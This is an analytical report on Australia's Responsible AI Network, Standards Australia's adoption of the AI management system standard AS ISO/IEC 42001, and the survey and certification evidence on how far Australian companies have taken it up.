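# The Responsible AI Network, Standards Australia and the uptake of ISO/IEC 42001 in Australia

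## The network, the standards body and what AS ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Responsible AI Network (RAIN) is an Australian Government programme that offers companies guidance and events on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. The National AI Centre (NAIC) runs it with partner organisations, including Standards Australia, which develops the country's technical standards. In February 2024 Standards Australia published AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the Australian edition of an international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews by which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. The standard is voluntary, and a company can pay an independent auditor to confirm that it follows the standard. The network gave Standards Australia a way to reach companies that might adopt it.

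### The network and its partners

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched the network on 16 March 2023. The National AI Centre was then part of CSIRO, the national science agency. *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (CSIRO, 2023) lists six pillars for the programme: law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. The centre's director, Stela Solar, said that many organisations had difficulty finding their way through international standards when they built or introduced AI. This difficulty made a standards body an obvious member of the network.

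Nine "knowledge partners" joined at the start. Three represent industry (the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia) and three do research (CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, or UTS). The other three are The Ethics Centre, the Committee for Economic Development of Australia and Standards Australia. The commitment was fairly loose. According to UTS's *HTI joins Responsible AI Network as knowledge partner*, the Human Technology Institute undertook to work with other members, develop content and contribute expertise. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which now runs the network, lists a seventh pillar, design, and a tenth partner, the Governance Institute.

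Standards Australia has no higher title than the other partners. It called itself a "founding Knowledge Partner" in *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry*, and in *Unlocking the potential of AI* it said it had "joined" the network to inform businesses about standards. CSIRO and the department also call it a knowledge partner, and none of the three says Standards Australia leads the standards pillar. As the only standards body in the group, it was the natural source of material for that pillar. But the programme belongs to the centre, and the two must share any credit for later uptake of the standard.

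The National AI Centre moved from CSIRO to the industry department on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. CSIRO had founded the centre in 2021, iTnews reported in *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. In the May 2024 budget, the government set aside A$21.6 million over four years for a remodelled centre and an advisory board, both inside the department, according to iTnews's *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). CSIRO therefore still ran the centre when the network launched and when the standard was published in Australia, about four and a half months before the transfer.

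### Standards Australia, its AI committee and the 2020 roadmap

Standards Australia is a not-for-profit company, not a government agency, and traces its origins to 1922. It represents Australia in the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. In *Who We Are*, Standards Australia says it does not regulate, enforce or certify compliance with standards. It sold its commercial assurance business in 2003, and companies that want a certificate must now go to another organisation.

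Technical committees of outside experts and interested parties write the standards. The committee for AI, IT-043, follows the work of JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee on AI that ISO and IEC created in 2017. Standards Australia formed a "mirror committee" in late 2018 at the request of stakeholders, according to a passage that Barnold Law (2019) reproduced. A mirror committee studies the international drafts and decides its country's position on them. The Consumers' Federation of Australia, which has a representative on IT-043, says in *Artificial intelligence* that the committee develops the Australian position in SC 42. IT-043 also adds finished international documents to the Australian catalogue, including a technical report on bias in AI-aided decisions, which Standards Australia publicised in *Artificial Intelligence standard to help industries mitigate bias in AI systems* (2023) two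 days before the network's launch.

Standards Australia had argued for some years that Australia should play a larger part in this work. The federal budget of May 2018 provided for three reports on AI, one of them a roadmap for standards. Standards Australia's *Developing Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opened the consultation, with roundtables planned in six cities. The roadmap appeared on 12 March 2020.

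The roadmap's case rested largely on the AI that Australians buy off the shelf, though Australia also develops some of its own, as Sadler reported in *An Aussie voice in AI standards*. If foreign suppliers build to international standards, a country of buyers has an interest in what those standards contain. The roadmap therefore urged the government to nominate experts for the international work and to broaden the mirror committee, where sectors such as agriculture and resources were underrepresented. It also recommended that Australians use the AI committee to raise concerns about inclusion, and that the government back a "security-by-design" initiative, according to Investing News Network's *Australia Urged to Play Bigger Role in Global AI Standards*. It also aimed to streamline requirements for managing privacy risk, so that companies selling in several countries would face fewer conflicting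 demands. The summary in *Australian AI Standards Roadmap* places this under the goal of making Australian business more competitive.

One proposal bears directly on what came later. In the release that accompanied the roadmap, Standards Australia (2020) quoted Lee Hickin, then chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia, who welcomed its proposed work on a management system standard for AI. That was three years before the network existed, so the network cannot take credit for the idea. (Hickin went on to run the National AI Centre after its move to the department.)

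### When an Australian Standard binds

A company must comply with an Australian Standard only where legislation, regulation or a contract refers to it, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Do all products have to meet Australian standards*. By the department's count, a third of the approximately 7,500 Australian Standards appear in federal, state or territory regulation. Safe Work Australia (2023) likewise says there is no general duty to conform to standards in workplace safety. It adds that a safety law that cites a standard usually means one particular version, which stays in force until the law is amended.

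A contract is the easiest way to make an AI management standard binding. A bank could require its suppliers to meet AS ISO/IEC 42001, and a supplier that signed and then failed to meet it would be in breach. Even without a contract, a business that falsely claims to meet a standard may breach the Australian Consumer Law's rules on misleading conduct.

This makes one of the promises in the adoption announcement look too strong. Standards Australia (2024) wrote that companies adhering to AS ISO/IEC 42001 can "ensure regulatory compliance". A good management system may well help a company to keep track of its legal duties. It does not discharge them, and privacy and discrimination law apply to a certified company exactly as they apply to any other. (The government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 is a separate document, and despite its name it is guidance and not an Australian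 Standard at all.)

### The standard, clause by clause

ISO and IEC published the international text in December 2023, and the Australian edition followed on 16 February 2024. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is an identical adoption, so a company that meets the Australian text also meets the international one. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the template that ISO uses for its other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already uses one of those standards will recognise most of the headings.

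Clause 4, on context and scope, requires an organisation to identify what in its business and surroundings affects its AI, whether it develops, supplies or uses the systems, and who has an interest in them. It must then set the boundary of the management system. The boundary matters to anyone reading a certificate, because a company can limit it to one product or one office.

Clause 5 puts the responsibility on top management, which must adopt an AI policy and assign roles and authority for carrying it out.

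Most of what is specific to AI is in clause 6, on planning, which contains two assessments that are easy to confuse. The AI risk assessment starts from the organisation and its objectives: what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether that exceeds the level of risk the organisation has decided to accept. The AI system impact assessment covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society, including under foreseeable misuse. The organisation must take the results into account when it assesses its risks. It makes sense to keep the two assessments separate because a tool that is a minor business risk for its owner might seriously affect a person it turns down.

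After the assessments comes risk treatment. The organisation chooses how to deal with each risk and which controls (specific safeguards or procedures) it needs. It must then compare its choice with Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls in nine areas:

- policies
- internal organisation
- resources
- impact assessment
- the AI system's life cycle
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
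- relations with suppliers and customers

The comparison helps a company avoid overlooking necessary controls. The company need not apply all 38 controls and may add its own, but it must record the outcome in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the company included and left out. This is probably the system's most informative document for an outsider, because it shows where the company decided that a safeguard was unnecessary. Annex B gives guidance on putting each control into practice.

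Clause 7 covers support: money, competent staff, awareness, communication and record-keeping. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out what it planned, and to repeat both assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to monitor results, run internal audits with impartial auditors, and have top management formally review the findings. Under clause 10, the organisation must correct any nonconformity (a requirement it has not met), look for the cause and check that the remedy worked, after which the cycle starts again.

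IT-043 had already adopted a related document six months earlier. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), published on 25 August 2023, gives 30 pages of guidance on how organisations that develop or use AI can manage the risks specific to it. It sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it. AS ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a process for assessing AI risk, and AS ISO/IEC 23894 offers advice on designing one. Since September 2025, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) has offered similar guidance on the other assessment, covering when and how to assess a system's impact on people and how to document the result.

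### A hypothetical recruiter

In its 2019 discussion paper, Standards Australia used the screening of job applicants as an example and suggested that standards might set baseline requirements for good governance in that area. Suppose a recruitment company in Australia, with 200 staff, buys a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant for each vacancy. The company, the tool and all the figures below are invented.

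The recruiter first decides what its management system will cover. It did not build the CV tool, so it records its role as a user of AI. It puts the tool in scope and leaves out the chatbot that some consultants use to draft job advertisements, with a note to reconsider in a year. The managing director signs an AI policy, which includes a rule that no applicant may be rejected on the tool's score alone. The head of operations becomes the tool's owner, with authority to switch it off.

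The assessments come next. The risk assessment identifies three problems worth acting on: the vendor could change the model without telling anyone, CVs could leak, and consultants in a hurry could stop reading anything below the top twenty. The impact assessment finds that the tool may mark down people with gaps in their work history, many of whom will be parents who took leave or applicants who have been ill. Wrongly rejecting a candidate does the recruiter little harm, as there are usually others, but the candidate may miss out on a job and will probably never learn why.

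The recruiter chooses four measures. It negotiates a contract term requiring the vendor to give notice of model changes, and it restricts access to the CV store. Each month a consultant reads 50 low-scoring CVs to look for good candidates the tool missed. Applicants get a plain notice that software helps to sort their applications, with an address for complaints. The statement of applicability links these measures to the controls on suppliers, on use and on information for interested parties. It excludes the control on preparing training data because the vendor trains the model and the recruiter has no access to the data. An auditor might accept that reason, but would probably look harder at what the recruiter asked the vendor about the data before buying the tool.

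Six months later, an employee from the finance team carries out the internal audit and finds that nobody did the monthly reading in March or April, which is a nonconformity. The only consultant assigned to the task was on leave, so the company names a deputy. At the management review, the directors consider the audit, nine complaints and the results of the monthly readings. They decide to stop using the tool for senior roles, where it missed the most good candidates.

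An outside auditor would ask to see the scope, the policy, both assessments, the statement of applicability, the vendor contract, training records, the log of monthly readings, the internal audit report and the minutes of the review. The auditor would also talk to consultants to find out whether they know the policy and whether the log matches what they do. A missing reading for March would not necessarily make the recruiter fail the audit, but it would look considerably worse if nobody had noticed it.

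### No pass mark for the AI

The central limit of AS ISO/IEC 42001 is that it tests how an organisation manages AI but sets no performance threshold for any AI system. An auditor would not, for example, feed a thousand CVs into a hiring tool and mark the results. Annex C lists robustness, fairness and safety among eleven objectives that an organisation might choose to pursue, but the standard does not set an error rate, a level of accuracy or a permissible gap between groups of applicants.

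Suppose the invented tool overlooks 30 per cent of well-qualified applicants and a rival product overlooks 5 per cent. The standard sets no maximum. The recruiter sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could conform while using the first tool if it considered the figure, recorded its reasons, told its directors and kept monitoring the tool. An auditor could question whether the reasoning was serious but would have no required rate to compare the figure with. Two certified recruiters could therefore use tools of very different quality. By contrast, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains that mandatory product safety standards can require goods to meet particular levels of performance before anyone may supply them.

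Leaving the numbers out makes some sense, because a standard that covers every kind of organisation and every use of AI could hardly set one error rate that suited both a CV tool and a medical scanner, and any figure would soon be out of date. The process requirements also have some practical effect, since without the monthly reading this recruiter would not know that its tool missed anybody. Still, Standards Australia lists "Demonstrated responsible use of AI" among the standard's outputs, which is more than an audit of management can establish. An audit can show that somebody is responsible for the tool and is checking on it, but how well the tool treats applicants has to be tested separately.

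### Adoption, conformity assessment, certification and accreditation

Four terms describe what different parties do with a standard, and people who write about AI governance often run them together.

Standards Australia *adopted* ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2024 by publishing the international text as an Australian Standard. People also say a company "adopts" a standard when it starts to follow it, but it is clearer to call that *uptake*, because a country can adopt a standard that none of its companies ever use.

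*Conformity assessment* is any check that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements, whoever does the checking. The recruiter could go through the clauses itself and declare that it conforms, its largest client could send someone to check, or the recruiter could hire an independent firm. All three are conformity assessments, but they do not deserve equal trust.

*Certification* is narrower. An independent body audits the recruiter and states in writing that its management system meets AS ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the scope the recruiter chose, which here includes the CV tool but not the chatbot. It certifies how the recruiter manages the tool, so the vendor could not honestly use it to advertise the tool as certified.

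*Accreditation* is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. In Australia, the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand (JASANZ) grants it. The recruiter would be certified rather than accredited, but it should ask whether its auditor is accredited for this particular standard, since a firm without that accreditation can still issue a certificate. Confusingly, Standards Australia also uses the word for its approval of other organisations that want to write Australian Standards.

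## The programme's own record: workshops, papers, courses and events

The National AI Centre and Standards Australia began teaching companies about AI standards in May 2023, almost nine months before AS ISO/IEC 42001 came out. The network and Standards Australia ran five online workshops together. Standards Australia also held a webinar, sold a course and organised in-person sessions, some with the centre's support and some without. Crediting the network with later uptake requires distinguishing between these activities.

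| Date | Activity | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Workshop: introduction to AI standards | The network and Standards Australia |
| Mid-2023 | Workshop: AI concepts, terminology and life cycle | The network and Standards Australia |
| 7 September 2023 | Workshop: responsible and inclusive AI | The network and Standards Australia |
| 29 November 2023 | Workshop: data-centric AI | The network and Standards Australia |
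| Early 2024 | Workshop: the management system standard | The network and Standards Australia |
| 7 March 2024 | Webinar with Harm Ellens | Standards Australia |
| From April 2024 | Two-hour online course | Standards Australia and the Australian National University |
| 7 November 2024 | Session in Sydney on applying the standard | Standards Australia, with the centre's support |
| 25 February 2025 | Session in Brisbane on applying the standard | Standards Australia, with the centre's support |
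| May–June 2025 | Workshops in eight Southeast Asian countries | Standards Australia, with the Australian Government |
| 20–24 October 2025 | Meeting of the international AI standards committee | Standards Australia |

### Five online workshops

In June 2023, Standards Australia announced the workshop series for businesses, industry representatives and governments. The first workshop had already taken place on 23 May. Technology Decisions' *Last chance to register for AI standards workshop* (2023) advertised it as free and online. The speakers were Aurelie Jacquet, chair of the AI committee IT-043; Kobi Leins, a committee member who works on AI governance and international law; Louise McGrath of the Australian Industry Group; and Adam Stingemore, a general manager at Standards Australia. They gave an overview of AI standards in Australia and abroad, and explained why a business that develops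 or introduces AI should care about them.

The second workshop covered basic vocabulary, the stages of an AI system's life cycle, how standards are developed, and the main standards existing or in preparation. The speakers included Ian Oppermann, then the New South Wales Government's chief data scientist. Standards Australia also made a podcast episode on the same theme, *AI Concepts, Terminology, and the AI Lifecycle*, with other guests, including the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses.

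For the third, on 7 September, Standards Australia (2023) brought in people from outside the standards field. Jacquet led a panel of Kate Bower from the Human Technology Institute, the analytics specialist Sarah Dods, Jonathan Earthy of Lloyd's Register and Eric Qin, who was in charge of regulatory matters and quality at franklin.ai. They discussed what "responsible and inclusive" AI means, how unwanted bias hinders it, and how human-centred design and existing standards might help.

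The next event was about data and took place on 29 November, according to CSIRO's *Data-centric AI with the Responsible AI Network and Standards Australia*. Oppermann moderated, and four researchers (Fatemeh Vafaee, Roman Marchant, Kimberlee Weatherall and Thierry Rakotoarivelo) discussed how organisations can get, manage and use data for AI, and the role of standards.

The workshop on the management system standard came last, although the June announcement had listed it before the one on data. ISO and IEC did not publish the standard until December 2023, which probably explains the change. NATA's *Accreditation Matters Platinum Sponsor* (2024), a post by an Australian accreditation body, gave 29 February 2024 as the date of the next workshop, which was most likely this one, but did not name its subject. Jacquet, Leins, Bennett Moses and Harm Ellens, a consultant who sits on IT-043, explained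 what the standard is, why it matters for risk and governance, and what a company gains by implementing it. No panellist represented a company that had already implemented the standard, though few companies could have done so within three months of its publication.

CSIRO's summaries of the first four workshops do not name a particular standard that companies should use. The network's recommendation is clearer in CSIRO's *Responsible AI Network resources archive*, a reading list arranged by the network's pillars, where ISO/IEC 42001 is the only entry under "standards".

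A company could have improved its practice considerably through the network without reading AS ISO/IEC 42001. Seven of the twelve workshop recordings on CSIRO's page come from sessions with other organisations. The Gradient Institute taught fairness measures and data curation, Data61 presented a catalogue of design patterns for responsible AI, and National Australia Bank and the Australian Human Rights Commission showed a tool for assessing human rights risks.

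### Would standards slow innovation?

At the first workshop, the panel discussed the worry that international standards could stifle innovation in AI. Standards Australia called this a misconception in its account of the event. It argued that standards harmonise frameworks, build confidence and lower barriers to trade, and so help with the concerns about trust, privacy, security and data quality that come with rapid adoption.

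The trade argument is the easiest to accept. The Australian text is identical to the international one, so a Melbourne software company with a customer in Singapore can build one management system and show the same certificate in both markets. This helps only if the foreign customer asks for the certificate, and does little for a company that sells only in Australia. The confidence argument is also plausible, but it depends on buyers knowing what the certificate covers.

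Neither point really answers the worry. A small company may fear that impact assessments and internal audits will take up its engineers' time or delay a launch, and a standard that lowers trade barriers can still do both. Standards Australia's account of the panel includes no figures, named companies or studies that would show which effect is larger. Stingemore had made the same argument at the network's launch in March 2023, when Standards Australia quoted him as saying that "standards drive innovation and competitiveness", also without evidence. Of the four panellists, one worked for Standards Australia and two sat on its AI committee, so it is not surprising that they agreed with it.

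Leins later made a more direct argument in an interview with Standards Australia (2024). She said that mechanisation had caused many deaths, that engineers then began to study safety as a subject of its own, and that research found production rose as safety and governance improved. She thinks the same holds for software, although the ease of changing software and the need to manage data complicate it. If she is right, the worry is mostly mistaken. But she did not name the research, and well-run factories may have been both safer and more productive. Her other example, a deadly steamboat fire in New York that led to safety reforms, supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary standards. Leins herself called standards "the cobblestones of governance" that prepare the way for regulation.

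The partners could have made a better argument from the design of AS ISO/IEC 42001. The standard prescribes no technical method and lets each company set its own risk criteria, so it is unlikely to lock anyone into an outdated kind of AI. Cost is a harder problem. Standards Australia seems to have recognised this, because by spring 2024 it was promising a handbook to make implementation manageable for small and medium-sized companies. On this evidence, the innovation argument is reasonable for exporters but has not been proven for everyone else.

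### Four papers, a webinar and a course

Standards Australia published four papers to accompany the series. The first was ready within two weeks of the opening workshop. In presenting it, Standards Australia described standards as "essential to the responsible uptake of AI". Two others covered responsible and inclusive AI, and data-centric AI. On data-centric AI, it argued that the risks in data matter more as more companies adopt the technology. The fourth paper explained the management system standard, which Standards Australia called "a powerful new tool".

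*AI is transforming communities, cultures, and economies*, an article on the business news site SmartCompany, opens with gender bias, privacy breaches and racial profiling, then introduces AS ISO/IEC 42001 as a response. In another SmartCompany article, Oppermann mentions an American lawyer whose AI-assisted research produced fake case citations. That article also invites readers to register for Standards Australia's course.

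Harm Ellens's webinar on 7 March 2024 was Standards Australia's own event, which it announced without the network in *Registrations are open for our Responsible AI Management webinar* (2024). *Responsible AI Management Webinar* addressed technology professionals in particular. The webinar's most useful result is a set of written answers to the audience's questions, in Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event*. These answers are more specific than anything in the workshop summaries.

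One person asked what share of Australian businesses was ready to adopt the standard. The answer, which Standards Australia labelled anecdotal, was that organisations likely to fall under American or European regulation were starting to prepare, and that they made up a low single-digit percentage. It attributed their preparation to foreign law and did not mention the workshops. Several Australian financial organisations were working towards the standard, and a Canadian bank had trialled certification against the draft.

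The answers also gave practical advice, which the workshop summaries lack. Companies should expect the first step to be the hardest, because it takes a lot of people to list all the AI already in use and decide what the management system will cover. Technical leads should read ISO/IEC 5338 on the AI life cycle, and ISO/IEC 23894 can help with risk assessment for generative AI. For most organisations AS ISO/IEC 42001 "may well prove sufficient" as an internal framework, but makers of devices with embedded AI and firms that automate financial recommendations might need other standards. Every organisation's legal duties are separate from the standard.

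One answer in the webinar included the false claim that the European Union's AI Act "mandates adherence to standards like" AS ISO/IEC 42001 for high-risk uses. The Act does not require the certificate, as the security assessor Gaurav Vikash points out in a guide for companies. An Australian exporter who relied on the webinar could have paid for certification believing that European law required it.

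On 29 April Standards Australia (2024) announced its course with the Australian National University. The two-hour online course, which participants can take at any time, introduces AI, the standard and AI risk management. Standards Australia's *AI Management System Standard* lists a price of A$210 and the option of group bookings. Participants receive a certificate of completion. It shows only that one person took the course, but a customer who sees "certificate" and "42001" on the same page could easily mistake it for certification of the company's management system.

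### Sydney, Brisbane and two messages on compliance

The in-person sessions were meant to focus more on implementation. Kobi Leins presented the Sydney session at IBM's office on 7 November 2024, according to Standards Australia's *AI Event* page. The Brisbane session was held at Amazon Web Services' office on 25 February 2025. Each lasted two and a half hours and was open to small and large companies, with a limit of three people per organisation. Participants would look at examples of AI use, compare their own organisation's approach with good practice, and learn the plan-do-check-act cycle on which the standard is based.

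Standards Australia promised that both sessions would explain why "compliance and rules-based approaches are no longer fit for purpose", in the words of its *AI Event* notice for Brisbane. A year earlier, when it adopted the standard, it had recommended it as "a route for regulatory compliance", and it used nearly the same words to sell the course. A manager who read both claims could fairly ask whether the standard was a way to comply or a replacement for complying.

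The two can be reconciled if "compliance" means different things in them. In the adoption notice it means obeying the law, while in the event notices it probably means going through a fixed list of rules once and considering the job finished. That is a bad way to manage AI, because a supplier can change a model afterwards. A company could use the standard's cycle of repeated assessment to notice such changes and to keep up with its legal duties. Leins seems to have held a similar view, since she said in her interview that companies need to learn which laws already apply to AI.

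Read literally, though, the event notices go too far. The law still consists of rules, however quickly the technology develops, and so does AS ISO/IEC 42001. Standards Australia could more easily have defended the more modest message that following rules is necessary but a company also has to keep checking what its AI does.

### After Brisbane

Standards Australia next took the material to companies in Southeast Asia. Its *Responsible AI Training in Southeast Asia* lists one-day workshops for senior executives in eight cities, from Manila on 26 May 2025 to Bangkok on 18 June, and describes them as building on the organisation's programme with the National AI Centre.

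In October the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI held its plenary meeting in Australia. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts, and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, the events body BESydney and the Human Technology Institute sponsored the week. By then the subcommittee had published 39 standards and was working on 45 more, up from the 17 and 26 that Standards Australia counted at the network's launch. Jacquet described the choice of host as a testament to the leadership of Australia's committee. That may well be true, but the experts met to write standards, and leadership in writing them does not show that Australian companies are adopting them.

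Standards Australia (2025) opened an online training platform for Australian companies late that year, including a course on AI management systems. In May, Standards Australia (2026) added two more AI courses, on developing responsible systems and on data-centric AI. On 14 September, Standards Australia (2026) announced that it was closing the platform and no longer accepted new enrolments. It said the platform had provided "valuable insights" for future products, but did not explain the closure or say how many people had enrolled. Its newsletters for February and August 2026 advertise no AI event, with or without the network.

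The network continued. The National AI Centre's *About the network* page still lists Standards Australia as a partner and promotes webinars, an events calendar and an AI Week in November 2025. However, none of the page's ten resources is specifically about AS ISO/IEC 42001, which was the sole subject of the standards entry in the older CSIRO list.

### Activity without figures

Neither partner reports workshop attendance, paper downloads, course completions or any evaluation of what companies did afterwards on its pages about this work. The closest they come is a remark in the course announcement by Kareen Riley-Takos, then Standards Australia's chief operating officer, that the adoption of the standard "saw vast local interest", but she gave no number. In-person sessions were limited to three people per organisation, which suggests that the organisers expected to fill the room but does not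 show that they did.

This record therefore shows what the programme did but cannot show whether it had any effect. It would be the same whether hundreds of companies or none had built management systems after a workshop. The partners could probably find out, since people who registered for the Sydney and Brisbane sessions agreed to let both organisations collect and use their details. They could ask the companies that attended whether they bought the standard, assessed themselves against it or hired an auditor, and compare the answers with those of similar companies that did not attend.

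## Surveys and certificates: how far companies took the standard up

The National AI Centre sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Responsible AI Index, a survey by the market research firm Fifth Quadrant. Both editions touch on the standard. Companies have also begun to announce certificates. Uptake appears common in the surveys but rare judging by the certificates.

### The 2024 baseline

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* is based on a 15-minute online questionnaire that 413 people completed between 11 March and 22 April 2024. The survey opened less than four weeks after Standards Australia published AS ISO/IEC 42001. All the respondents had significant influence over AI strategy in an organisation with at least 20 employees that was using AI or introducing it. Fifth Quadrant recruited them from a specialist business panel, a pool of people who have agreed to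 take surveys.

Of the 413, 68 per cent said they already knew that ISO had released an AI management system standard. The share was 47 per cent among organisations with the fewest responsible AI practices and 76 per cent among those with the most. Fifth Quadrant then asked the 280 people who knew of the standard whether their organisation intended to implement it. Sixty-six per cent said it did, across all business functions that use AI, 29 per cent said it did across some of them, and 5 per cent said no or were unsure.

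The 95 per cent applies only to people who had heard of the standard, or about 266 of 280 respondents. That is 64 per cent of the whole sample of 413. About 45 per cent of the sample intended to apply the standard everywhere they used AI, and just under 20 per cent in some functions.

Even 64 per cent is remarkably high for a standard that was four months old internationally, and other answers in the same survey make it hard to take as a forecast. Only 33 per cent of organisations said they monitored industry standards. Just 27 per cent had clearly designated roles for the responsible use of AI, and 26 per cent had assessed the impact of their systems on people, society and the environment, both of which AS ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Fifth Quadrant also noted a "say-do" gap. On average, 78 per cent of respondents agreed with flattering statements about their AI, but only 29 per cent had carried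 out the matching practices. For example, 79 per cent said their leaders could be held accountable for the impact of AI, almost three times the share that had designated roles.

### A third claim to have it in place

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 respondents in April and May 2025, using the same kind of panel and the same minimum organisation size. Fifth Quadrant asked which AI standards or guidelines each organisation "currently" had in place, and 94 per cent named at least one. The report contains no new figures on awareness or intention.

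That category is very broad. The most common answers were the Australian Government's AI ethics principles (46 per cent) and the organisation's own standards or guidelines (43 per cent), so a one-page internal policy would count. Even in the lowest-scoring group, whose members had implemented an average of four or five of 45 responsible AI practices, 81 per cent said they had standards or guidelines.

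About a third of the sample, or roughly 140 to 150 organisations, said they had the ISO management system standard in place. This is the most direct survey evidence of uptake, but it fits poorly with other answers in the questionnaire. Only 25 per cent of the sample had clearly designated roles for responsible AI. Even if all of those organisations were among the ones claiming the standard, around a quarter of the organisations claiming it would still lack the designated roles that clause 5 requires. Only 30 per cent of the sample carried out impact assessments, which is also below the share claiming the standard, and 32 per cent monitored industry standards.

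Practice also changed little between the surveys. The share of organisations monitoring standards fell by one percentage point and the share with designated roles fell by two, while the share doing impact assessments rose by four. Differences of this size could easily be chance, since even a random sample of about 400 has a margin of error of nearly five points either way. If most of the organisations that stated an intention in 2024 had started work, roles and assessments should have become noticeably more common a year later.

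As a rough comparison, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* cites research by BSI, a British standards and certification company, in which 26 per cent of business leaders worldwide said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. The samples differ, but it would be surprising if a larger share of Australian organisations had finished aligning with it than had started worldwide.

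### Why the percentages run high

The index's panel leaves out most Australian businesses because it excludes organisations that have fewer than 20 staff or do not use AI. Small enterprises make up 98 per cent of the business community, according to the Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025). The 68 per cent therefore describes people who direct AI strategy in medium and large organisations that use AI. People who choose to answer a survey about AI may also know more about AI than those who don't.

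Nobody checked the answers against documents, and most respondents were assessing work for which they were partly responsible. A manager could also unknowingly understate adoption, if a compliance team had adopted the standard without telling the head of innovation. But exaggeration seems more likely, given the gap between what companies say and what they do.

The wording of the survey questions makes this worse. The 2024 awareness question described the standard without giving its number, so someone who vaguely remembered an ISO document about AI could reasonably answer yes. The intention question set no deadline and did not mention cost or certification. In 2025, "in place" could mean that a company had passed an audit, followed parts of the text or bought a copy.

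Survey results depend heavily on the sample and the questions. The Governance Institute's survey of 344 professionals in February and March 2025, also sponsored by the National AI Centre, had no question about AS ISO/IEC 42001. Its closest question was about governance frameworks for AI. The most common answer was risk management processes (47 per cent), followed by accountability systems between executives and employees (27 per cent) and record-keeping (26 per cent). Only 6 per cent had a grievance procedure for people affected by AI, whereas 36 per cent in Fifth Quadrant's survey a few weeks later claimed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions.

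The institute also published case studies of five organisations that it considered leaders in AI. Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank referred to the government's ethics principles, while the software company MYOB and a children's charity referred to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. None of the five mentioned ISO/IEC 42001.

### KPMG Australia's certificate

A certificate is stronger evidence, because an outsider has examined the company. KPMG Australia, the accounting and consulting firm, was the first in the country to obtain one. It formed a team in February 2024, the month Standards Australia published the standard, and was certified about eight months later. BSI (2024) announced the certification on 16 October and described a detailed audit of KPMG's governance, project management and the way its staff work with AI.

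KPMG Australia gave staff KymChat, its own version of ChatGPT, in March 2023 and extended it to clients that July, according to techpartner.news' *KPMG Australia becomes world's first to achieve ISO AI certification* (2024). A tax tool followed in June 2024. BSI's announcement does not state the scope of the certificate, so a client could not tell from it whether the audit covered either tool.

techpartner.news reported that BSI brought in an overseas auditor for the final assessment because this kind of certification was so new. Accounting Times attributes the same detail to KPMG. Local expertise was evidently scarce. BSI did not announce any accreditation for this standard until 9 December, almost eight weeks after KPMG's certificate, when it reported that the Dutch accreditation council, RvA, had recognised BSI (BSI, 2024).

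KPMG therefore seems to have received an unaccredited certificate. That does not mean the audit was bad, since accreditors usually want to watch a certification body at work before they approve it, and the first clients of any new scheme tend to receive unaccredited certificates. But in October 2024 no accreditor had yet confirmed that BSI was competent to audit AI management systems, so a customer had only BSI's general reputation to rely on.

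The claim that KPMG was first also changed as it spread. BSI said KPMG was the first organisation in the world that BSI had certified, but the techpartner.news headline left out that qualification and called KPMG the world's first. In a factsheet for its consulting services, KPMG Australia calls itself the first organisation in Australia to be certified and presents this as a reason to hire it.

### Five more certificates in 2026

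BSI (2026) announced Sekuro's certificate on 20 April. Certificates for Nexon Asia Pacific (2026), Clayton Utz (2026) and MinterEllison (2026) followed. *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (techpartner.news, 2026) mentions a fifth company, Revio.

| Organisation | Announced | Business | Certification body | Claim to be first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG Australia | October 2024 | Accounting and consulting | BSI | First in the world with BSI |
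| Sekuro | April 2026 | Cybersecurity consulting | BSI | First cybersecurity business in Australia |
| Nexon Asia Pacific | May 2026 | IT services | Intertek SAI Global | First with Intertek SAI Global |
| Clayton Utz | June 2026 | Law | Not named | First Australian law firm |
| MinterEllison | September 2026 | Law | Not named | None |
| Revio | September 2026 | Cybersecurity and AI risk advice | A Good Certification Group | "Among the first" in the region with that body |

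Almost every company here is called the first at something, but these claims depend largely on their qualifiers. BSI's headline called Sekuro the first to achieve "BSI AI certification", although BSI had certified KPMG 18 months earlier. The text below the headline made the narrower claim about cybersecurity. The trade press was more careful with Clayton Utz. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) described the firm as "reportedly" the first.

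Only MinterEllison published the scope of its certificate, which covers how the firm governs, uses and monitors AI platforms for legal research, document review and advisory workflows. A client can therefore ask whether the tool that reviewed its contracts is one of those platforms. The firm also said that it faces annual surveillance audits and must renew the certificate in 2029.

Clayton Utz's head of AI, Simon Newcomb, told So that an external auditor had found the firm's governance to operate at "the highest levels of best practice". A certificate cannot establish this, because an auditor checks whether an organisation meets the requirements and does not rank it against others.

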